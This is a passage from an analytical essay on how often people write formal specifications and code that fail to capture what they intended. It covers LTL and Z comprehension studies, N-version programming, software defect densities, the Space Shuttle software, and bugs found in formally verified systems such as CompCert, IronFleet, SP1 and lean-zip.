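The same laboratory then tried to improve the scores. In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) borrowed the idea from teaching that people understand rules better if they have to use them. Fifty-five adults completed the experiment, which used a simpler game where the only answers were "valid" and "invalid". One group just answered. The others first had to draw routes for the blue piece, either three that met the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that met it and lost before answering "invalid". Half of those who drew routes got automatic feedback on whether their routes met the specification.

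| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy weren't significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. The overall accuracy of 65% isn't clearly better than the earlier 45%, because guessing between two answers already gives 50%. Without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew violated the specification they were supposed to illustrate.

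Finding three winning routes is also poor evidence that a specification is valid, since a fourth might lose. One participant used a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, and then ask whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better than formal methods experts. They also suggest that software could find edge cases and show them to the reviewer.

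### Earlier studies of Z

In the 1990s, psychologists and computer scientists asked similar questions about Z, a specification language that uses set theory and logic to describe a system's data and what each operation does to it. Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, suggested that formal descriptions lead people into the same kinds of errors and biases that psychologists had found with logical statements in natural language. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1997), in *Quantified reasoning in formal specification*, tested computing scientists trained in logic and Z for these errors, using statements about "all" or "some" things of a kind. Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, brought together a series of such experiments.

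According to Siu and colleagues' summary of the work, one habit that Vinter's participants carried over was matching bias. People with this bias pay attention to the cases that a rule mentions, whether or not those cases matter. Somebody checking the rule "if the valve is open, the pump is off" may look at open valves and at pumps that are off, because the rule mentions both, and forget to look at running pumps, where a violation could turn up. When a formula referred to familiar things, participants also drew on what they knew about those things instead of on the formula itself. Years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the kind of training people had received. Short courses helped them to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly.

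A later study seems to contradict this. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested students taking a course in specification and verification. The students were right 89% of the time about the meaning of Z's symbols, 79% about logical implications ("if ... then" statements), and 63% about operations with incomplete descriptions.

Differences between the tasks explain most of the disagreement. Recognising symbols is like knowing vocabulary, and scores fell as the questions demanded more reasoning, which is what Vinter had tested. The students were also in the middle of a course on the subject. Even 79% is not especially reassuring, because a reader who misinterprets each implication with probability 0.21, independently of the others, has about a 39% chance of reading four correctly.

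### Several authors for one specification

If one person's formula is unreliable, several people could write it separately and compare the results. Engineers had a similar idea for programs, called N-version programming. Several teams write a program for the same task, the computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. In theory, the method is extremely reliable if the versions fail independently. Two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand should then both fail on only one in a million.

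John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from a single specification in English. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and each had to pass an acceptance test. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

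Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and students who hadn't copied from each other got the same parts wrong.

These were mainly implementation errors. If the specification had been wrong, every program that followed it would have been wrong in the same way, and the vote would have been unanimous. To catch specification errors, several people would have to write the specification separately, starting from what the client wants.

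The LTL surveys suggest that their mistakes would coincide too. One question in the 2022 survey asked for a formula that says that red is on in exactly one state. A tempting answer is

`eventually(red and next(always(not red)))`.

The formula is true if red is on at some point and then stays off for good. Red may also come on before that, so a light that flashes five times and then goes dark satisfies the formula. Twelve students in round 2, two formal methods researchers in round 3 and three students in round 4 wrongly assumed that "eventually" picks out the first time red comes on. Fourteen more people made this error in the later surveys, including some at the symposium, and people in different countries who had never met wrote the same wrong formula.

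Some made-up figures show how much this matters. Suppose three authors each write every clause of a specification, each gets 10% of clauses wrong, and the majority version wins. If errors are independent and those who are wrong always agree with each other, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of clauses. Now suppose one clause in ten is hard, and authors get hard clauses wrong 55% of the time and easy ones 5% of the time, which still averages 10%. The majority is then wrong on 6.4% of clauses. On the hard clauses, the majority is wrong slightly more often than a single author, 57% of the time against 55%.

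It's better to treat disagreement as a warning than to settle it by a vote. In the example with hard clauses, all three authors are wrong together on 1.7% of clauses. If they discuss every clause on which they differ, and always resolve it correctly, only those errors remain. This is much better than the 10% for a single author, but it would be 0.1% if their errors were independent, and they would have to discuss about a fifth of the specification. So several authors are worth having, but multiplying their error rates together underestimates the errors they share. There is even less reason to multiply error rates for AI systems, because repeated runs of one model presumably have more in common than 27 students do.

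### Tools, practice and AI help

These error rates don't estimate how often professionals get specifications wrong. Most of the participants were students or members of the public, and many had no more training than a lecture or a short tutorial. They also had less at stake than someone specifying a braking system, and so less reason to check their answers. Students in the 2022 survey got full credit for any honest attempt, and the capture-the-flag players earned 67 cents for each correct judgment.

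The students in round 2 could check whether a formula was well formed but weren't supposed to check what it meant. An engineer could ask a tool for sample runs, and might within seconds see one where red comes on without blue. But as Greenman and colleagues note, a tool that compares a system with a formula finds no error if both are wrong in the same way.

On the other hand, the tasks in these experiments were smaller than real ones, which made them easier. A panel with three lights has far fewer interacting conditions than a real specification, and most of the capture-the-flag players failed even on STL formulas of 17 to 49 symbols. The experiments don't show whether better tools and stronger incentives make up for harder problems.

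Experiments with AI help are still new. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025), in which students wrote specifications with ChatGPT, could cite no earlier work on the question. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students with six weeks' experience of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, each worked on six tasks. They did some by hand and some with an AI tool that wrote the missing specifications. The students succeeded more often and finished faster with the tool. However, the code came with tests that only a correct specification would satisfy. Somebody had therefore already written down much of the intended behaviour, the part that people in the other experiments found hard.

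Other evaluations ask people to rate what the AI produces. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated AI-written specifications from 1 to 5, partly on how well they captured what the program was meant to do, and the system scored well. The students had training in the specification language, so their ratings are some evidence of quality. But the capture-the-flag players with the most training were just as confident when they were wrong, and a rating doesn't show whether the student would have noticed a missing condition.

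Language models that translate English into LTL make some of the same mistakes as people. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) sorts the 137 errors in the models' failed translations into nine kinds. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 18 it lacked a temporal operator such as "always". Another 23 errors produced formulas that could be true even when the system violated the requirement, like the formula about red and blue without its "always". Only two were syntax errors, which a check against the formal language's grammar is sure to catch.

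## Defect rates in ordinary software

Most of the people in those experiments were solving small puzzles for course credit or a few dollars. Professional programmers write in formal languages all day. They face much larger problems, but they also have better tools, colleagues who review their code, and more to lose if it fails. The defects in their programs give some idea of how often people who know a formal language well still write something in it that doesn't do what they intended.

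The usual measure is defect density, the number of known defects per thousand lines of code. It's easy to calculate and hard to interpret.

### How people count defects

Kan's textbook chapter *Software Quality Metrics Overview* gives the standard definitions of error, fault and failure. An error is a human mistake, a fault is the flaw it leaves in the software, and a failure is an occasion when the software doesn't do its job. Kan uses "defect" and "fault" interchangeably. A fault can cause many failures, or none until some rare situation comes up years later.

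Organisations disagree on which defects to count. According to *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement*, a guide last revised in 1999, some count only failures after release, while others count every fault found at any stage. They also disagree on what counts as a line. Some include comments, and some count instructions instead of physical lines. The guide gives the resulting variation as up to a factor of five, even within one programming language. A program with 100 known defects could have 10 per thousand lines under one rule and 2 under another.

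The count also depends on how hard people look for defects and how much the program is used. Suppose two programs each contain 10 defects per thousand lines. A team that finds 80% of them will report a density of 8, while a team that finds 20% will report a density of 2. Several Hewlett-Packard systems that showed no defects after release turned out never to have been used.

The measured defect rate also depends on the length of the observation period. In Kan's experience with operating systems, it takes about four years after release to find more than 95% of the defects, so a count after 12 months will miss some.

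An average can also hide a lot of variation within a program. In one commercial system of 1.7 million lines, users reported 481 faults in a year, or about 0.3 per thousand lines. But 80 of these were in its smallest part, which had only 4,000 lines and therefore 20 faults per thousand lines.

Kan recommends that companies compare their defect rates only with their own past rates. This is good advice, but people keep comparing rates between companies because they want to know what's normal.

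### Published figures

*A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* collects several figures from the early 1990s. A 2007 blog post, *Bugs per lines of code*, and Bugayenko's lecture slides, *Defects Density*, both quote others from Steve McConnell's programming handbook, *Code Complete*.

| Code | Defects per thousand lines | What the count covers | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical software, USA and Europe | 5–10 | Known defects after release | Conference talks and unpublished reports |
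| Leading US companies | 4.44 | First 12 months after delivery | *Business Week*, 1991 |
| Leading Japanese companies | 1.96 | First 12 months after delivery | *Business Week*, 1991 |
| Motorola projects in 1990 | 1–6 | Not clear | A 1992 paper about Motorola |
| Normal development | 20–60 | Fixes | Cobb and Mills, 1990 |
| Industry average | 15–50 | Errors in delivered code | *Code Complete*, in the blog post |
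| Industry average | 1–25 | Errors in delivered code | *Code Complete*, 2004 edition |
| Microsoft, during testing | 10–20 | Defects found in-house | *Code Complete* |
| Microsoft, after release | 0.5 | Defects in the released product | *Code Complete* |

The two industry averages come from the same book. The higher one is presumably from an earlier edition, and people still repeat it. Both summarise industry experience rather than measure a particular set of programs. The Microsoft figures come from a 1992 source that the blog post cites only as "Moore". The range of 5 to 10 is no more reliable. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* describes most of the published numbers as data about anonymous companies, in a form that nobody can check.

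Some popular figures are even harder to trace. Embedded Muse (2000), a newsletter for engineers, credits the Software Engineering Institute with an estimate of about 60 errors per thousand lines of typical code. eWeek credits the Sustainable Computing Consortium with "as many as 20 to 30 bugs". Neither publication names a document, and no primary source has turned up for either figure. The figure of 60 matches the top of Cobb and Mills' range, but they were describing fixes in normal development practice. If the figure comes from there, it is weak evidence of how many errors remain in the software users receive.

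Delivered software has usually had between a fraction of a defect and a few dozen defects per thousand lines of code. A more precise estimate would depend on definitions that most of these sources don't give.

### The Space Shuttle's flight software

The best-known low defect rate is that of the Space Shuttle's flight software. *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996), by the journalist Charles Fishman, reports that the last three versions, each 420,000 lines long, had one error each, or about 0.002 per thousand lines. The last eleven versions had 17 errors in total. Fishman puts the number for a commercial program of similar complexity at 5,000, or about 12 per thousand lines.

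The comparison is less fair than it looks. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes each version as a composite of code added over 15 years, some of which had never changed. Most of the 420,000 lines had presumably already been through many rounds of testing. Kan would divide the errors introduced in a new version by the number of lines added or changed in it, which would give a higher density.

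Orr, who worked on testing the software, gives a fuller history in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015). The team recorded 2,764 errors before the first flight in 1981. When Challenger was lost in January 1986, for reasons unrelated to software, the program still contained over 300 errors that people found over the next 25 years. If the program was about as long in the 1980s as in the 1990s, that makes roughly 6.6 errors per thousand lines found before the first flight, and at least 0.7 remaining after nearly five years of flying. Fishman's figure of 0.002 is for the same software.

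From later records, Orr estimates that about one error in 50 could have killed the crew, which would be around 55 of the 2,764. The shuttle flew with some errors of this kind. In September 1981, astronauts were practising an emergency landing in a simulator when the main flight computers froze. A routine had restarted before finishing its first run, and a value that nobody had reset sent the computers to an arbitrary place in the program. The shuttle had already flown once with this fault. Engineers found another in March 1986, after it had been on board for 24 flights. It could cause harm only if engines failed at a particular moment, but in that case even the backup software couldn't have saved the crew.

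The contractor, United Space Alliance (2001), reported "no critical PASS errors discovered in flight" (PASS is the main flight program). This is compatible with Orr's account, because Orr describes errors found on the ground.

For the people on board the Space Shuttle, the chance of a failure mattered more than the density of faults. NASA put the risk of losing the crew to a software error during ascent at 1 in 600 for the first flight and 1 in 4,400 for one of the last. The overall risk of losing the crew and vehicle fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90.

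Even with all these corrections, the shuttle's software was unusually good by the 1990s. The National Research Council attributes this to a demanding process. The team removed each fault it found, identified the cause, changed whatever part of the process had let the fault through, and searched the rest of the program for similar ones. About 275 people supported the flight software and the tools around it. The shuttle's programming language gave programs a definite meaning, but so do the languages used for ordinary commercial software. Defect rates can therefore differ this much between programs written in formal languages, so most of the difference must come from something other than formality.

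### What causes defects

A proof can exclude implementation errors, so it would help to know what share of defects they make up, which plain counts don't show. Robyn Lutz (1993) studied the causes of software errors that engineers found while testing two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of the study under the same title, gives 87 safety-related errors for Voyager and 122 for Galileo, meaning errors whose effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

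Lutz found that the most common source of these 209 errors was the requirements. Either the requirements documents did not match what the spacecraft needed, or engineers had misunderstood how the software connected to the rest of the system. Proving that the software matched those documents would not have removed the errors.

However, the errors in Lutz's sample come from a late stage of testing, when engineers ran the parts of the software together. Programmers had already had a chance to find mistakes within individual parts, so requirements errors are probably a smaller share of all errors made than of those in the sample. The sample is still relevant, because the errors that remain at this stage are the ones that threaten a mission.

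Better planning would not have prevented all of these defects. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, report that engineers keep discovering requirements for complicated systems such as spacecraft after deployment.

More recently, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 incidents that occurred in operation between 1962 and 2023, 90% of them in aerospace. In each, software did something unexpected or failed to act, leading to a death, a lost vehicle, a delay or at least a close call.

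| Finding | Share of the 55 incidents |
|---|---|
| Software gave wrong output, as opposed to stopping | 85% |
| Extra code could have prevented the incident | 40% |
| A traditional programming error | 16% |
| Nobody could reasonably have known beforehand | 16% |
| A fault in the language, compiler, tools or operating system | 0% |

These categories can overlap, and they don't cover everything. Prokop's table lists the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, caused by a mix-up between metric and imperial units, as a data error, not as missing code or a traditional programming error.

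Prokop suggests that the software arguably "performed exactly as programmed" in all 55 cases. The traditional programming errors include the rounding that made a Patriot missile battery's clock drift and, on the first Ariane 5 rocket, the conversion of a number into a format too small to hold it. A proof would most obviously have helped with incidents of this kind. In the missing-code incidents, a proof would have helped only if somebody had thought of the situation and put it in the specification.

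The 40% figure is rough. NASA's teams asked, with hindsight, whether adding some code could have averted the incident, which is true of many accidents. Missing code can also be an ordinary implementation error if the programmer overlooked an existing requirement. And the sample contains only serious, well-documented incidents, so we can't infer from it how common any cause is among defects in general. But the figure is consistent with Lutz's finding that simple slips cause only a minority of the serious problems left after testing.

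Some faults depend on the hardware as well as the code. In July 1984, engineers found that the shuttle's flight software might leave the wrong delay between the "arm" and "fire" commands to the device that separated the boosters and fuel tank from the shuttle. Orr puts the chance of the bad timing at one in six. The team at first believed that the device would cope with it, but about a month later, hours before a launch, a test on the hardware showed that it wouldn't. Because the false assumption was about the hardware, a proof about the software that relied on it would have succeeded.

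### How many bugs a type checker catches

Types are a kind of formal specification that take little enough effort for ordinary programmers to use every day. A type specifies what sort of value goes in a particular place. In the Haskell example, the type of `inc` required it to take and return a whole number. JavaScript, the main language of web pages, doesn't check types before a program runs. Facebook's Flow and Microsoft's TypeScript let programmers add types to JavaScript and check them automatically.

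Gao, Bird and Barr, in *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), estimated how many bugs these tools would have caught. They randomly sampled 400 fixed bugs from public JavaScript projects. For each bug, they took the version of the program just before the fix, added types around the faulty lines, and ran both checkers.

Their example is a function that adds two numbers. If a programmer calls it with the number 3 and the text "0", JavaScript turns the 3 into text and prints "30". Once someone declares that both inputs are numbers, the checker rejects the call.

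Flow and TypeScript each caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 18.5%. Together they caught 63. The researchers think these figures understate the benefit, because the sample contained only bugs that had reached a public version of the code, and type checkers also catch many mistakes while the programmer is still typing. The researchers knew where each bug was when they added the types, which could have inflated the results. They argue that this makes little difference, because programmers usually change only a few lines at a time and would already have added types to the rest.

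The share also depends on how much the types can express. While the study was under way, Microsoft released a version of TypeScript that could require a value not to be empty, which raised the number of detectable bugs from 38 to 60. A stronger checker would presumably catch more. The strongest kind, a full verifier, can check properties like "the output is a rearrangement of the input", but programmers would have to write these properties down. In the study, adding types took about two extra symbols per bug.

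Of the bugs that neither tool could catch, 78% were what Gao and colleagues call errors in implementing the specification. This class is very broad, although its name suggests the kind of error that verification removes. It includes wrong conditions in "if" statements and a catch-all for other failures to do what the program should, which holds more than half of the uncaught bugs. Elsewhere, Gao and colleagues say that public bugs come mainly from misunderstanding the specification. Most of these projects probably had no specification beyond the developers' ideas and some documentation, and they worked out the intended behaviour from the bug report and the fix. The 78% therefore mixes slips by programmers who knew what was wanted with errors by programmers who had misunderstood it.

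### Comparing programming languages

If stricter languages prevent bugs, programs written in them should have fewer. In *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub* (2014), Baishakhi Ray and three colleagues looked for this pattern in projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. They reported statistically significant associations between eleven languages and the number of defects.

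Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, tried to reproduce the result. They could repeat the original analysis only in part, but they confirmed an association with defects for ten languages. They then redid the data processing and statistics independently and found several flaws in the original work. After they corrected these, only four languages had a significant association with defects, and the effect was "exceedingly small" even for those.

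Ray, Devanbu and Filkov, from the original team, answered the criticisms point by point in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* (2019) and argued that the two studies' results largely agree. Berger's group replied in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019). Whichever side is right about the details, a very small association is weak support for choosing a language to avoid defects.

This is consistent with the study of type checkers. Gao and his co-authors compared the same program with and without types, whereas the GitHub studies compared different projects by different people. Teams choose their languages, and a team that writes an operating system in C differs in many ways from one that writes a web page in JavaScript. Defect densities vary so much between projects, and even between parts of one project, that a real reduction of 15% could easily go undetected.

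### Defects in AI-written code

Defect density is an even worse measure for code that AI systems write. A language model can easily produce extra lines, so a program may get longer without doing any more. Kan argues that customers care about the total number of defects in a new release, not the number per line. Suppose a team ships 50,000 lines with 4 defects per thousand, then adopts an AI assistant and ships 100,000 lines with 3 per thousand. Its defect density falls by a quarter, but its customers get 300 defects instead of 200.

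The total doesn't show whether a model got the program wrong or misread the request, and both happen. The swapped values in Philipp's SSH component were an implementation error relative to the SSH standard. Models that leave out part of an English requirement when translating it into temporal logic come closer to misreading the request.

These examples show that AI systems make both kinds of error, but they aren't a random sample of AI-written code, so they can't show which is more common. To find out, someone would have to take a representative set of requests, have people judge the resulting programs against what the requesters wanted, and record for each defect whether the written request ruled it out. A count of failed tests or security warnings would leave out the last step and would also depend on how good the tests are.

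### What a defect rate can show

A program in a formal language nearly always has exactly one meaning, though some languages, such as C, leave the effect of certain mistakes undefined, so different compilers can treat them differently. The computer runs the program as written, and a defect is a case where the result differs from what somebody wanted. Even the lowest credible defect rates, applied to programs of hundreds of thousands of lines, mean that experienced people regularly write unambiguous text that doesn't do what they intended. This is strong evidence for the second premise of the argument from error rates.

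Ordinary defect rates are much weaker evidence about formal specifications. In most of these projects, nobody had written a formal specification, apart from types, for a tool to check the program against. The defects counted were departures from an English document, a customer's expectations or a programmer's own idea of the task. Someone writing a formal specification first might have noticed some of these misunderstandings, and a verifier would have caught many of the slips, but ordinary defect rates can't show how many defects would have remained.

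It is often unclear which kind of error a defect is. When F-22 fighters were first deployed abroad in 2007, their software had problems as they crossed the international date line. Prokop asks whether there should have been a written requirement that calculations take the date line into account. If there had been, the fault would have been an implementation error, and a proof could have ruled it out. Prokop thinks that requirements in practice are far less detailed than that, and that flying the route in a realistic test might have been a better way to find the problem.

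## Failures in formally verified systems

A defect is easier to classify when the system comes with a proof. A valid proof rules out implementation errors in the code it covers, so the fault must come from somewhere else. The specification may allow it, the proof may depend on a false assumption, software in the trusted base (such as the compiler or the proof checker) may be faulty, or the fault may be in an unverified part of the system. Researchers have found examples of each. Most are isolated reports, but two groups tested verified systems systematically.

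### Random tests of C compilers

Most proofs about source code assume that the compiler is correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested eleven compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number computed from its variables. They compiled the same program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the numbers. If one number differed from the rest, the compiler used for that version had probably made an error.

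This works only if every test program has exactly one meaning, which C doesn't guarantee. Its 1999 standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, which leave a program with no defined meaning, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between several options. Most of the complexity in Csmith's 40,000 lines comes from avoiding these.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, translated a comparison between 1 and 255 so that 1 came out larger.

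CompCert was one of the eleven compilers. Its developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program, but Csmith still found six faults that made it produce wrong code without warning. In one, CompCert treated −1 as larger than a value that could only be 0 or 1. All six were in the front end, an early stage that the proof didn't cover.

Two more faults came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction can hold only a 16-bit number, but the model left out this limit, so CompCert could produce instructions with numbers that didn't fit. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject such instructions, and it did, which made the error harmless. Smith was worried about this kind of gap between a model and the world.

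Csmith found bugs in the middle end of every compiler tested except CompCert. The middle end rearranges a program to make it run faster. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly because of the bug reports. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code faults, after about six years of processor time spent testing it.

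Csmith's programs don't use strings, recursion, floating-point numbers or several other common features, so the result doesn't cover those. Ordinary compilers also got much better without proofs. On a million random programs, version 2.4 of LLVM, another open-source compiler, produced wrong code about 7.5% of the time, and version 2.8 about 0.0002% of the time. However, LLVM's developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found, so the improvement was partly specific to that test.

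The compilers' faults were also less correlated than those of the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suspect this is because most compiler bugs are in the middle end, where compilers differ greatly in how they represent programs.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to keep their data consistent even if some of them crash or messages go missing. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three were research prototypes, between 20,000 and 54,000 lines long. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, simulating network and disk problems, and looking for bugs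 already found in similar systems.

| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed one request to take effect twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success although the prover had crashed |
| Layer between the proved code and the operating system | 11 | A server erased its last saved state before it had saved the new one |

Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang. Most came from false assumptions about the network or the disk. Verdi's programmers assumed that a single call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, but a call sometimes returns only part of the request. Chapar's algorithms required a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them.

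One of these crashes happened in code that a tool had generated from the proved part of Verdi. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on another computer called itself once for each missing request until it ran out of memory. The proof didn't cover memory use, much as the proof about `inc` treated whole numbers as unlimited in size.

The specification bugs weakened the guarantee, though they didn't affect the running servers. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, so IronFleet's code recognises repeats and ignores them, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the check off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single operation on a counter to change it to any value.

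IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug. They had known that the specification didn't cover repeats, and had left them out of their definition of the property they were proving. They responded by adding a comment to the code. Fonseca and colleagues replied that most applications would expect protection against repeats. A verifier can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the specification should have covered.

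The worst tool bug was in a program that ran the verifier on each of IronFleet's files. It read only the verifier's first message, so it missed a second message that appeared if the prover had crashed. After a crash, it reported that any program had passed, even one containing a false assertion. IronFleet itself came with mismatched software libraries that made the prover crash.

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, even though the researchers looked for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the study. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems and found 555 bugs, 12 of them in protocols.

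### Specifications that are too easy to satisfy

IronFleet's specification lacked a condition. A specification can also contain the right condition and still hold for an empty reason. Suppose that hardware engineers want a chip to answer every request, and write

`always(request → eventually(answer))`.

To verify a chip, engineers need a model of its surroundings, which determines what signals reach it. If the model mistakenly never sends a request, the formula "every request is answered" is true of every run, even for a chip that never answers anything. Engineers call this a vacuous pass.

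Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The 20% figure summarises their experience of first runs, before any corrections, so it isn't an estimate of how many vacuous passes remain in finished work.

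IBM's finding may not carry over to other fields either. Researchers who later checked more than 200 requirements for ten car components at Bosch found only one that was vacuous, though their tool couldn't handle one of the components. They checked whether other requirements made a requirement vacuous but didn't check it against a design, so they could have missed the kind of cases IBM saw.

Chapar had a similar fault in a program that tested whether users saw updates in a sensible order. If a post announcing a new photo had arrived, the program was supposed to check that the photo had arrived too. Instead it checked for the post again, so the check could never fail.

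A condition can also sound demanding and turn out to be weak. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the popular compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk by Lean's chief architect, presents its main theorem, which covers all data smaller than one gigabyte (2³⁰ bytes) and every compression level:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

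In words, anyone who compresses some data and then decompresses the result gets the original data back. This is an important property for a compression library, but two functions that merely copy their input also have it. If compress(data, level) = data and decompress(data) = data, then

decompress(compress(data, level)) = decompress(data) = data.

The theorem holds for the copying functions even though they never make the data smaller. It would also hold for a library whose format no other program could read. It applies only to compressed data that the library itself produced, not to damaged or malicious files.

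The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* lists other parts of lean-zip that the proofs cover, including DEFLATE (the compressed format zlib uses), Huffman coding (which gives common symbols shorter codes) and CRC32 (a checksum for detecting damage). A theorem that the output follows the DEFLATE format would exclude both the copying functions and the private format. But it still wouldn't require any compression, because DEFLATE lets a program store data unchanged with a few added bytes of labelling.

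The specification can't require every output to be shorter than its input. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two inputs would produce the same output, and the library couldn't recover both. Developers can instead measure how well a program compresses real files. De Moura notes that lean-zip also passed zlib's test suite.

### A bug outside the theorem

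SP1 Hypercube is a virtual machine, software that imitates a processor. After running a program, it can produce a cryptographic proof that it followed the program correctly, which others can check without running the program. Each such proof is about a single run, unlike a Lean proof about the machine. The processor it imitates is RISC-V, which has an official formal specification. In October 2025, SP1's developer, Succinct Labs, and Nethermind's security team announced that they had used Lean to verify "the correctness of the entire core", which covered 62 instructions.

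Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, worked out what the proofs about SP1 had established. SP1 records each step of a run as a row in a table, and accepts the row if it satisfies certain equations. The theorem about the ADD instruction, for example, shows that if SP1 accepts a row for an addition, the machine's state afterwards is what the RISC-V specification requires. So nobody can get a wrong addition accepted. The theorem doesn't show that SP1 accepts every correct addition. Each theorem also covers only one step, and combining the steps into a whole run depends on parts that the announcement listed as unverified.

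The bug was in JALR, an instruction that makes a program jump to a new address. The machine is supposed to add two numbers and then set the last binary digit of the sum to 0. SP1 left out the second part. If the sum is 1001, the program should continue at address 1000, but SP1 rejected the step because 1001 is not divisible by 4.

Lean had accepted a theorem about JALR, but the theorem assumed that the sum was divisible by 4 before the machine changed the sum's last bit, so it didn't apply to any of the cases where the bug appears.

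Removing the assumption probably wouldn't have exposed the bug, because the theorem was only about rows that SP1 accepts, and SP1 rejected these. The verification didn't require SP1 to accept every correct step, so Gunton treats the bug as outside its scope. According to a comment next to the assumption, it would follow from the equations in a newer version of SP1.

The bug was discovered when SP1 failed two of the 64 tests in a standard RISC-V test suite, one because of this bug and the other because of an instruction that SP1 had never implemented. Compilers almost never produce jumps of this kind, and when one occurs, SP1 crashes without producing a false proof. Someone could perhaps use the bug to stop a service, but not to get a wrong result accepted. Succinct fixed the bug in the next release.

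Alex Hicks then audited the remaining theorems with an AI agent, which listed what each one assumed and concluded and judged whether this was reasonable. The audit turned up errors that Lean could not have reported:

| State of the Lean proof | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Complete, with the right statement | 51 |
| Vacuous, because the assumptions contradict each other | 1 |
| Assumption excludes some valid inputs (JALR) | 1 |
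| Unfinished, with the wrong specification | 4 |
| Unfinished, with the right specification | 2 |
| No theorem | 3 |

The vacuous theorem came from a copying mistake. It included an assumption from a neighbouring instruction, so it assumed that the same table entry was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof. SP1's version of the instruction turned out to be right, and the corrected theorem was easy to prove. The four wrong specifications described loading one byte from memory, but they were for instructions that load two or four.

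Nethermind handled the 41 arithmetic and logic instructions, 40 of which have complete proofs. Succinct handled the other 21, of which 11 have complete proofs. The announcement mentioned several assumptions but counted all 62 instructions as verified. Anyone who relied on it would have been misled about the 11 instructions without complete proofs (one of Nethermind's and ten of Succinct's), even with no fault in Lean.

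### Faults in the trusted base

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* also describes fuzzing lean-zip, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to find ones that make it fail. Claude, an AI system from Anthropic, ran the tests. It received the code without the theorems or documentation, so that knowing the code was verified wouldn't make it give up. Over about 19 hours, it ran the program 105,823,818 times. The tests found no memory faults in the application code but exposed two other faults.

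The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use for tasks such as reserving memory. If a program asked for a block of nearly the largest 64-bit size, the runtime added a few bytes for its own records and the total wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved a tiny block and could write past its end. Every version of Lean up to then had the fault. Any proof about lean-zip assumes that the runtime is correct, so the fault was in the trusted base.

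The second fault was in the part of lean-zip that unpacks ZIP archives. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part. It's easy to lose track of which code has been verified, and the post itself at one point describes all the code in the test as verified, including the archive handling.

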